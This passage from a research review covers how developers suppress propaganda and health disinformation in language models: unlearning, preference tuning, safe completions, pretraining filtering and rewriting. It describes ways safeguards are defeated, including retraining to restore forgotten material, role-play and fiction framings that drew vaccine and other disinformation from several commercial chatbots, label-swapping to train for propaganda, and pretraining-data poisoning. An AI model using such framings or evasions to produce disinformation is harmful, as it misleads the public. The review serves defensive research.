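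Some new unlearning methods weaken when the model is retrained on the forgotten material, and some models that resist retraining do so only because unlearning has damaged them. *BLADE* (2026) almost eliminated leakage about the invented authors in ordinary questioning, but it lost ground when its developers retrained the model on the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but less well than a model retrained from scratch. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) examined unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that those that kept their general behaviour recovered a good deal of what they had forgotten, with RMU regaining 27 percentage points. Some that recovered little had collapsed, so resistance to relearning does not by itself show that a model has forgotten selectively.

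None of these retraining studies used a political or health narrative. They used hazardous knowledge, event dates, novels, invented authors, and facts about celebrities as a stand-in for private information. Paul and colleagues used medical claims but varied the wording of the questions, and Makovska and Fletcher used political narratives but varied the framing. The retraining studies may not have used narratives partly because Deeb and Roger's test requires facts that nobody can guess from one another, and the claims in a narrative fit together by design. For example, someone who hears that officials are hiding harm caused by childhood vaccines can guess much of the rest of the narrative.

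These results could understate or overstate the problem for narratives. A narrative is short and comes from pretraining, which should make it easy to restore, but its return would do less harm than the return of a weapons recipe. If harmless training undid the unlearning, the model would presumably regain the refutation along with the claim and end up roughly where it began. The serious risk is that someone retrains the model to assert the narrative, and that person can supply the text whether or not the model has forgotten it.

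### Open-weight and closed models

All the relearning results depend on someone being able to train the model further. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and the developer cannot repair or recall the copies. Unlearning must therefore withstand both deliberate retraining and routine fine-tuning by thousands of well-meaning users. Only the most recent methods come near that standard, in tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters and on material other than narratives.

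Hiding the narrative may be enough for a closed model, which runs on its developer's computers and only takes text from its users. Deeb and Roger concede that safety doesn't strictly require true removal if the information is hard enough to reach. However, Yang and colleagues point out that companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid interface. The developer can screen what customers upload, but screening for harmful text would miss the kinds of harmless text that revive forgotten knowledge. The developer's own later training might also revive it, so the developer would have to repeat its tests after every update.

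Developers of closed models can also use methods that work while the model is answering, without changing its parameters, for instance by altering the input or the internal activations. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. Only the developer can switch them off on a closed model, whereas users of an open-weight model could do so themselves.

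Forgotten material can also resurface in conversation, though newer methods show progress against this. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tested seven methods on 40 questions about invented authors, after reminding the model of related facts or reintroducing the forgotten material over several turns. The paper's own method, EASE, leaked almost nothing, with an overlap with the forgotten answers of 0.005 after the reminders and 0.007 after the reintroduction. A single exchange fully undid SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO.

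Even if a model forgot a narrative perfectly, a user could type it back in, just as they could with a model trained on filtered data. *UnUnlearning* (2024) therefore concludes that developers would still need to filter content while the model is in use.

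## Training a model not to write propaganda

A user can type a narrative back into a model that has forgotten it, so the developer still has to stop the model from turning that narrative into a persuasive article. One way is to train the model to write differently without removing what it knows. In principle, the historian and the parent then lose nothing, while the propagandist gets an article too flat to use. Jose and colleagues tried this after finding that GPT-4o still wrote propaganda 99% of the time when instructed not to.

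### Two articles on one thesis

Jose and colleagues started from 1,000 news articles, 553 of them propaganda, and had a language model summarise the main point of each as a short thesis. One thesis was that disagreements over customs were holding up the Brexit talks, and another was that Bahrain was ready to welcome more Filipino workers. They then asked three models to turn each thesis into an extreme position and write an urgent article arguing for it, using only favourable facts and leaving out opposing views.

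The models could do this even with ordinary news. The detector classified 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists, and to national or group feeling about three times as often. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the same request. Developers could evidently already train a model to refuse it, but OpenAI had not done so consistently, since GPT-4o complied. All of these models are old, released between 2023 and spring 2025.

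To build training data, Jose and colleagues had Llama 3.1 write a counterpart to each original article. The counterpart was neutral if the original was propaganda, and propaganda if it was not. The two articles in a pair share a thesis, and the only consistent difference between them is how that thesis is argued. A model therefore cannot learn to prefer the neutral one by avoiding a subject. It cannot rely on authorship either, because the neutral and propagandistic articles both include human and machine writing.

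### Three ways to learn from the pairs

Let x be a request for propaganda, y⁺ the neutral article and y⁻ the propagandistic one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the neutral article and minimises

L_SFT = −E[log π_θ(y⁺|x)]

This makes the neutral article a more likely reply to the request, but the model never sees an example of what to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses both articles. An older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer. DPO skips that step and compares the two articles directly:

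L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)))]

The symbols mean the same as in negative preference optimisation (NPO), the unlearning method. Deleting the term for y⁺ from the DPO loss gives the NPO loss, apart from a constant factor. The DPO loss falls whenever the neutral article becomes more likely relative to the propagandistic one, even if both become less likely. For example, if the neutral article becomes half as likely and the propagandistic one a tenth as likely, the loss falls, although the model has become worse at writing the article that the developer wants.

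Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, counters this by combining SFT with a preference term. Let p(y|x) be the average probability that the model gives to each token of an article. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps long articles from scoring lower merely for their length. Then

odds(y|x) = p(y|x) / (1 − p(y|x))

L_ORPO = E[−log p(y⁺|x) − λ · log σ(log(odds(y⁺|x)/odds(y⁻|x)))]

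The first term is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens, which rises if the neutral article becomes less likely. The second simplifies to λ · log(1 + odds(y⁻|x)/odds(y⁺|x)), where λ sets its weight. Suppose both articles start with an average probability of 0.5. Their odds are then equal, and the second term is 0.69λ. If training raises the neutral article to 0.6 and lowers the propagandistic one to 0.3, the odds become 1.5 and 0.43, and the second term falls to 0.25λ.

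### What the training changed

Jose and colleagues applied each method to the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They then asked the tuned models for propaganda on 250 new theses, using a prompt that was not in the training data.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
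| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

When asked for neutral articles, the original model used two or three techniques in each, and the detector classified 14% of them as propaganda. ORPO therefore brought articles requested as propaganda down to roughly the level of these neutral ones. Two people read 50 of the ORPO articles without seeing the detector's labels. One judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, and the other judged all 50 not to be.

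SFT alone achieved most of the reduction, so showing the model what to write mattered more than showing it what to avoid. SFT's 14% and ORPO's 10% differ by only ten articles, which chance could explain, though the evidence that ORPO used fewer techniques than SFT is much stronger. DPO left twice as many propagandistic articles as SFT while using slightly fewer techniques, so the number of techniques doesn't reliably show whether an article is propaganda. DPO may have done worse because its loss can fall while the neutral article becomes less likely. The method may also have needed different settings, since Jose and colleagues used similar ones for all three methods.

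### A calm article can still be false

The training targets manipulative writing, whether or not the thesis is true. This matters much more for the claim that vaccines cause autism than for Bahrain's labour policy. Jose and colleagues produced neutral articles by telling Llama to remove loaded language, present all viewpoints evenly and attribute claims only to credible sources. A model following these instructions for the vaccine claim could write a measured article that treats the question as open and cites the CDC's revised page. A detector trained on propagandistic style might well fail to flag it, and some readers would probably find it more convincing than an angry post.

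The tuned model also learns to replace what the user asked for, because the preferred reply to a request for propaganda is a neutral article, not a refusal. A propagandist will notice this at once, but a charity that wants an honest, emotional appeal for measles vaccination might get dull copy and never learn why. Jose and colleagues did not test requests for legitimate persuasion, so nobody knows how much the tuning dulls the replies to them.

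They also did not test whether the tuned models could still explain propaganda, which is the main advantage of leaving the knowledge in place. The models may well have kept this ability, because the training method, QLoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, and a thousand pairs of articles are unlikely to erase what a model knows about persuasion. But DPO and ORPO both make propagandistic text less likely, which could interfere with giving examples, such as when a teacher asks the model for a sentence that uses loaded language. A simple test would be to give the original and tuned models the same propaganda articles, ask each to identify and illustrate the techniques, and compare the answers.

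It is also unknown whether the effect survives further training. It probably doesn't, because a little retraining easily undoes ordinary safety training. A propagandist could also reuse the same data with DPO or ORPO to train a model to favour propaganda, by swapping the labels "preferred" and "rejected" in each pair of articles. They would have little reason to do this with Llama 3.1, because anyone can still download the original model. The method is more useful to a developer who applies it before releasing a model, or who runs a closed model and controls what users can access.

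### Requests in disguise

All the figures for the tuned models come from one openly manipulative prompt. Propagandists can also disguise what they want, and a later audit of commercial products measured the effect of this. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent 90 requests for health disinformation to each of six platforms between 27 and 30 November 2025. The requests covered six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism, that sunscreen causes cancer and that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Thirty were direct, thirty gave the model a role to play (characterisation), and thirty presented the task as fiction.

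Each request went into a new conversation with the default safety settings. Two reviewers independently read the replies and counted a reply as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer. They agreed on every reply.

| Platform and model | Direct (of 30) | Characterisation (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
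| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 |

Across the six platforms, 26% of the direct requests and 53% of the disguised ones produced disinformation. An evaluator who tried only direct requests would have judged Gemini completely safe, but it complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones. Modi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's safeguards depend more on a request's phrasing than on its substance. A model fine-tuned on paired articles could have the same weakness if its training prompts were too similar. Jose and colleagues varied their training prompts but did not report results for role-play or fiction.

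The zeros for ChatGPT and Claude show that a product can resist all three kinds of request. It is unclear how much of this is due to the models' training, because the platforms can also screen requests and replies with separate software. Results from 2023 suggest that such additions matter. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran GPT-4 that year, but only Copilot rejected every direct request. By 2025 ChatGPT had improved, while Copilot fulfilled nearly half of the direct requests.

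The scoring also doesn't measure how platforms treat honest users. Modi and colleagues sent only requests for disinformation, so a platform that refused every question about vaccines would have scored as well as one that answered parents accurately. Their rule on disclaimers is lenient, since a propagandist can delete a closing sentence that calls the article untrue and publish the rest. The audit covered English text on six topics, and several of the platforms have since moved to newer models.

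### From refusals to safe completions

A developer who trains a model only to comply or refuse has to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. People can get past that sorting by disguising a harmful request, and it also fails honest users who ask about the same subjects. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI adopted an approach it calls safe completion, in which training scores the reply instead of the request. It penalises replies that break the safety rules, more heavily for worse violations, and rewards the rest for being helpful. A model can earn a reward by giving the safe part of an answer, or by declining and offering something useful instead.

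The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* announced a version that embraced "intellectual freedom" and was meant to cover every reason for a model to refuse. The latest revision is from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That value favours explaining a narrative over withholding it.

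In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the red lines unchanged. One of these forbids using the models for targeted or scaled manipulation.

The worked examples in the October 2025 edition show where OpenAI drew the line between explaining propaganda and writing it (OpenAI, 2025).

| Request | What the model should not write | What it should offer |
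|---|---|---|
| A pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS | The pamphlet, even with a disclaimer | How such pamphlets work, warning signs of radicalisation, ways to counter them |
| A letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor | The letter | A persuasive letter without the personal targeting |
| Posts that use economic anxieties to stir anti-government feeling among young Britons | The posts | Posts on personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |
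| An example of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", with an explanation | The quotation without critical framing | The quotation, marked as propaganda, with the reason it is harmful |

The reply about the pamphlet is a safe completion. It describes the appeal in general terms, as an "us against them" story that promises belonging and urges quick action, but contains no passage a recruiter could copy. The historian and the teacher would get most of what they need. The rule on disclaimers is also stricter than the one Modi and colleagues used.

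OpenAI's rule on political persuasion depended mainly on the audience. The model could write a speech persuading the general public to support a candidate, but not one designed to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. In one example, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant information and the general case for the opponent, but not arguments tailored to him. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

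OpenAI's rule on targeting draws a different line from the one in the paired articles. Jose and colleagues would clearly classify a speech that frightens the whole electorate as propaganda, but OpenAI's rule would not by itself exclude it. Conversely, a letter tailored to one voter could manipulate through its choice of facts while using few of the techniques that Jose and colleagues count.

On disputed political questions, OpenAI wanted the model to describe the main positions fairly without choosing one, and to argue for any of them on request. The model could even argue that Stalin was a good leader, as long as it acknowledged the millions of deaths. OpenAI saw refusing to discuss a polarising subject as a way of taking sides. But on questions of fact, the model was to follow the evidence, so a parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism should get a plain answer, however political the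 subject has become.

The rules were less clear about the propagandist's vaccine post. A post for the general public targets no group and promotes no violence, so neither the political manipulation clause nor the extremism clause plainly covers it. But ChatGPT produced no disinformation in Modi and colleagues' audit a month later, so the product appears to have been stricter than those two clauses.

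Other models have followed their written rules less closely. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, using other models as judges. The older GPT-4.1 averaged 79% for following OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% against the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts that document, which emphasises character and virtue, with OpenAI's rules of action. In the 2025 audit, products from both companies resisted every request, so strong safeguards seem possible with either style of guidance.

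OpenAI also let the model translate, summarise, classify or correct text that the user supplies, even in some cases where it would have refused to write that text. This lets someone paste in a suspicious post and ask what is wrong with it. OpenAI reasoned that a user who already has the text gains little from a transformed copy. That is plausible for dangerous instructions but less so for propaganda, because a translated or reworded post can reach people whom the original could not. OpenAI acknowledged that a model often lacks the context to recognise such misuse. To address it, OpenAI relied on monitoring and blocking outside the model, and on usage policies that ban producing political messages at scale.

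## Filtering, rewriting or keeping manipulative text in pretraining

Unlearning and training against propaganda both start with a model already trained on the narrative. A developer who still controls the pretraining data can act earlier. If the data includes the post about the boy who stopped speaking a week after an injection, the developer can delete the post, rewrite it to explain what is wrong with the claim, or keep it and correct the model's behaviour afterwards. Researchers have tried all three approaches on models of one to seven billion parameters. They studied dangerous biology, toxic language and harmful web text in general, so applying their findings to manipulative narratives is partly inference.

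### Deleting the document

The strongest evidence for suppression of any kind comes from deleting text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without material on the biology useful for making weapons, to produce a model that lacks that knowledge.

Their filter had two stages. A language model first compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classified as being about dangerous biology. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A cruder version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which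 was 8.4% of the pretraining data.

On multiple-choice questions about the biology that was filtered out, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the model with the crude filter scored 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they scored 36% and 24% respectively. Filtering lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than two points.

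O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal representations of a forbidden topic, much as the unlearning method RMU does. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered material.

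The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on the comparison. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU in models of 1.8 billion parameters. Restoring the lost knowledge took only 1.5 times as much text after deleting whole documents as after RMU, but 13 times as much after deleting individual tokens. Filtering's advantage over RMU also increased with model size. O'Brien and colleagues could not test the more robust unlearning methods of 2026, which appeared after their study.

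Filtering did not stop the models from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and included the abstract containing the answer with each question. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the test with further training defeated every defence the researchers had.

A model is safer if it cannot use a weapons recipe in its prompt. But it must be able to use a manipulative narrative there to help a user who pastes in a post and asks what is wrong with it. Filtering alone leaves this ability intact. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could let trusted users connect it to a database of the knowledge it lacks. A historian could connect it to a library of fact-checks in the same way.

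### Why narratives are harder to filter

A biology filter can remove many harmless documents without doing much damage. The crude version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and the model's general knowledge barely suffered. Most of those documents were probably harmless, since the version with a classifier removed only 0.9% at its most permissive setting. A crude filter for the vaccine narrative would do more damage, because it would also remove most of the fact-checks. A better filter would have to distinguish documents that assert the claim from those that report or refute it. The biology filter didn't need to make this distinction, because a dangerous method is just as dangerous in a critical article.

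A popular narrative is also harder to remove completely. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small share of the documents. The vaccine narrative turns up in comment threads, jokes, interviews and court reports. If a million documents asserted it and a filter caught 99% of them, 10,000 would remain. Glarou and Jaggi note that the model still learns as usual from the documents a filter misses.

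Glarou and Jaggi's own remedy is to push the model away from chosen texts during pretraining. This worked without a filter in a small model, but the model lost less general ability when a filter was also used. They add that the texts to push against can differ from the texts to delete. A developer could therefore push against posts that assert the narrative but not against fact-checks. However, the posts and fact-checks share so many phrases that the conflict between forget set and retain set would probably return.

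O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps to undo the filtering is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training text. The dataset they used cost over $200,000 to make, together with its tests, whereas anyone can collect thousands of vaccine posts for free.

Some developers filter by source instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers blocked web domains linked to Russian state media, drawing on restrictions by Latvia's media regulator. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. They argued that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so agreement with the state looks more common on the Russian web than it is. The argument is good, but a topic filter also removes any dissent that remains online.

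Lists of sources also have gaps. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media, which can help developers find such material in their training data. But it also notes that state narratives spread through social media and across borders, so a list of domains misses copies posted elsewhere. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines a more deliberate route, in which attackers plant text on ordinary websites that accept outside content. The attack succeeds if the text survives the steps that turn web pages into training data.

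Whoever runs the filter also decides what counts as propaganda. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment research is unintentionally equipping censors, points out that keyword and domain filters can remove particular facts or historical events, and that filters built on language models can remove viewpoints. A government could use the vaccine filter's design to remove accounts of a massacre from training data. If it filtered a public dataset, it could also influence models whose developers didn't know about the filtering.

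Large developers also have a commercial reason to hesitate before filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power, leaving low-quality text unfiltered can work best. The finding concerns low-quality text rather than harmful text, but it means that discarding text can make a model less capable. Current filtering is modest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, lists sexual content and personal data among the material filtered out, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training.

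### Rewriting the document

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep the information in harmful web text while changing what a model learns from it. They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Two cheaper models then scored the rest, and each page received the higher of the two scores. In a test, only 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher also received at least a 3 from this combination. One scoring model that the team tried also wrongly gave a 3 to a regional climate forecast, citing financial advice and harmful activity. Such a mistake does less harm here than in a filter, because a page with that score is rewritten rather than removed.

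The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcast scripts, conversations and other formats for schoolchildren. Its instructions were to keep the core ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read out of context. This produced over 100 billion tokens of recontextualised data.

One original page shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of three Black victims and mentions that Americans bought such postcards as popular souvenirs. The rest of the page invites readers to comment. In the rewritten version, a child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these killings were called lynchings, connects them to racism and says that everyone deserves to be treated with kindness. A model can learn from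 this that the picture records a crime. But the opening that Maini and colleagues print leaves out the town, the year and the souvenir trade. A historian would perhaps most want readers to know about the souvenir trade.

The pipeline turned each page that scored 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request and the other declines, gives a reason and, where suitable, offers an alternative. It then turned the dialogues into articles that teach the moral point. Maini and colleagues call these articles moral education.

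The last part keeps harmful text but labels it. The pipeline inserted a special warning marker at random places in unsafe passages, so that the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. When the model generates text, a method called SafeBeam uses these predictions to compare several continuations at once and discard the half that the marker is most likely to follow.

Maini and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on these data and fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Nearly all versions then refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences emerged after the models were also trained on school mathematics. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled after this last step, and their average score on nine tests of general ability.

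| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Markers and SafeBeam added | about 8% | not given |

Deleting everything unsafe made the model more compliant than leaving it in. Adding the rewritten pages then lowered the compliance rate by ten points, to only five points below the unfiltered model's. Most of the fall from 38.8% to 8% therefore came from the other parts. Maini and colleagues single out moral education as the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by five points, less than the refusals did. They added the parts in one fixed order, so a later part might have had a larger or smaller effect on its own.

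The team had to add the markers during pretraining. When it added them only during fine-tuning, the model still fulfilled about 30% of the harmful requests after the mathematics training. The drawbacks seem small. On 300 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the new models were no less helpful, although the team reports a modest rise in over-refusal elsewhere in the paper. Scores on a trivia test fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, possibly because rewriting loses some facts.

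These results support contextualising less directly than they appear to, because the scoring guide gives conspiracy theories a 4. If the classifiers followed the guide, the post about the boy would skip the rewriting step and become a refusal, then a moral lesson. A milder vaccine post might score 2 and go to Llama, which was instructed to explain why an idea is sensitive, but not whether it is true. Llama also had no sources to check against, so it could easily introduce errors.

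A developer who wanted recontextualised data about the narrative would have to write different instructions, because the rewritten post would need to correct the original's claims, much as a good answer to the user who pasted it in would. That takes research as well as rephrasing, although current models are far better at both than Llama 3.1 was.

The test of persistence was also mild. It used further training on mathematics problems, which weakens a model's safety training only by accident, whereas a propagandist would train the model on propaganda. The filtered biology models faced a harder test: deliberate training on the subject that had been filtered out of their data.

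### Knowledge and inclination

Deletion gave the most durable safeguard on record in one experiment but made the model worse in the other. To investigate this contradiction, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and one on text with harmful content filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers, and it was considerably easier to corrupt when the researchers put such examples into the prompt.

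They propose that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, which are tendencies that need no precise information, such as abusive language or a willingness to help with anything. A model cannot reconstruct virology methods if it has never read a virology paper, but it can put together an insult from ordinary words without having read one. This distinction fits both sets of results, but it is still a hypothesis, and the retest used small models.

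The vaccine narrative involves both knowledge and propensities. The name of the journal, the number of children in the 1998 study and the accusations against particular officials are knowledge. Asserting a cause from timing alone, or writing a frightening story on request, is a propensity. If the hypothesis is right, a filter would remove knowledge that a historian could use while leaving the propensities that a propagandist could exploit.

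Token-level filtering might separate the two better. One version, loss masking, keeps a passage in the model's input but does not train the model to predict it. A developer could mask the sentence in a fact-check that states the claim and train on the rebuttal that follows. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, masking took three times as much retraining to undo as RMU did. It was more durable than deleting whole documents but less durable than deleting tokens.

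### When to start

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by a largely overlapping team, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when the measures began. They used the same data and model size and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. One model trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout.

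The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models right after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% was safest. With SafeBeam, starting immediately produced the safest model in all three comparisons, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. The model trained only on safe text was again the least safe right after pretraining with ordinary generation.

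The early start was not always better with SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues also used an automated attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply. The later starts were much more robust to this attack than the early start when SafeBeam was on, and timing made no noticeable difference when it was off.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can absorb lessons about harm, and that earlier lessons may teach it only shallow rules of thumb. This is a guess, and the design does not fully isolate the effect of timing, since a model that starts late also sees fewer rewritten pages and refusals. They reply that more of this material did not consistently make a model safer. But their error bars come from sampling each model five times, so they do not show how much the results would have differed with a second pretraining run.

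An early start also seemed to help with trivia. The model trained with the measures from the beginning answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 10.0% for a start at 20% and about 6% for the other two models. Text that a filter would delete may carry many ordinary facts, which could explain the gap. But something else in the set-up may be responsible, because in the earlier paper, training on safe pages alone hardly changed the score on the same test.

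### Keeping the document

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text and deliberately added toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step.

They then tried to make the models less toxic, mainly by steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They looked for the directions in those activations that best separate toxic from harmless text, picked the 30 parts of the network where the separation was clearest, and pushed the activations there away from toxicity. The table shows the toxicity of the models' output on two sets of prompts, rated from 0 to 100 by an automated tool. Prediction loss measures damage to general ability, and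 lower is better.

| 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic than the equally steered clean model, with almost no loss of ability. On ToxiGen, it was even less toxic than the strongly steered clean model. Strong steering nearly eliminated the 4chan model's toxicity but reduced its ability the most. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. At higher shares their toxicity rose again, but it stayed below the clean model's.

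Toxic pretraining data also helped with methods other than steering. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% toxic data. With supervised fine-tuning, the toxic data lowered toxicity by less than two points. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained with toxic data. Without steering, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on both.

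Li and colleagues explain this through the way a model stores concepts. A network represents many more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. If v_i is the direction of feature i, with length one, they define its entanglement as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

A value of 0 means that the feature has a direction to itself, and a value near 1 means that it nearly coincides with another. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the highest entanglement among them is at least

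√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

They tested the idea on a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, where this minimum is 0.43. A feature with few examples in the training data was more entangled than the rest, but its entanglement fell towards the average as the number of examples increased. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction probably overlaps with those of unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. Tests on the language models gave some support. Simple classifiers using the models' activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, and the improvement was clearest in the parts of the network where the classifiers were already most accurate.

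Manipulative text differs from toxic text, however. Toxic text is often recognisable by its wording, and a model can usually make the same point without the abuse. A manipulative article may be polite, and whether it misleads can depend on a fact it leaves out. A model may not represent manipulation as a single direction in its activations, or the nearest direction may also cover honest warnings about measles. The 4chan posts came from the forum's politically incorrect board, where conspiracy theories are common, but Li and colleagues did not measure whether the models had become more likely to repeat those theories. A model trained on raw posts could learn to recognise abuse and also pick up false beliefs.

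Keeping the text also makes safety depend on the later correction. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without steering and get the version that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. A developer who kept the vaccine posts unaltered would run a similar risk. Rewritten posts should be safer in this respect, because a model that has lost its refusals would still have been trained on the claim mainly alongside the evidence against it.

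## How well models recognise manipulation techniques

A model that explains what is wrong with a post must first find the manipulation in it, and so must any software that selects posts for rewriting before pretraining. Researchers usually treat this as a labelling task. The model reads a news article or social media post, marks each stretch of text (called a span) that uses a manipulation technique, and names the technique.

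### Marking a span and naming the technique

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) listed 18 propaganda techniques and had professional annotators mark them in 451 articles. The resulting Propaganda Techniques Corpus contains 7,485 marked spans, and much later work builds on it. There was no standard number of techniques, and earlier lists ranged from seven to the 69 then on Wikipedia.

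A newer scheme of 23 techniques renames some of the old ones and adds five, including appeals to values and "consequential oversimplification", the claim that one step will lead to disaster. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 48,000 labelled Arabic and English texts, sorts the 23 into six groups.

| Group | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language, exaggeration or minimisation, vagueness, repetition |
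| Reputation | Name-calling, questioning the reputation, doubt, guilt by association, appeal to hypocrisy |
| Justification | Appeals to authority, fear, popularity and values; flag-waving |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification, consequential oversimplification, false dilemma |
| Call | Slogans, conversation killers, appeal to time |
| Distraction | Red herring, straw man, whataboutism |

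The post about the boy who stopped speaking might contain this passage:

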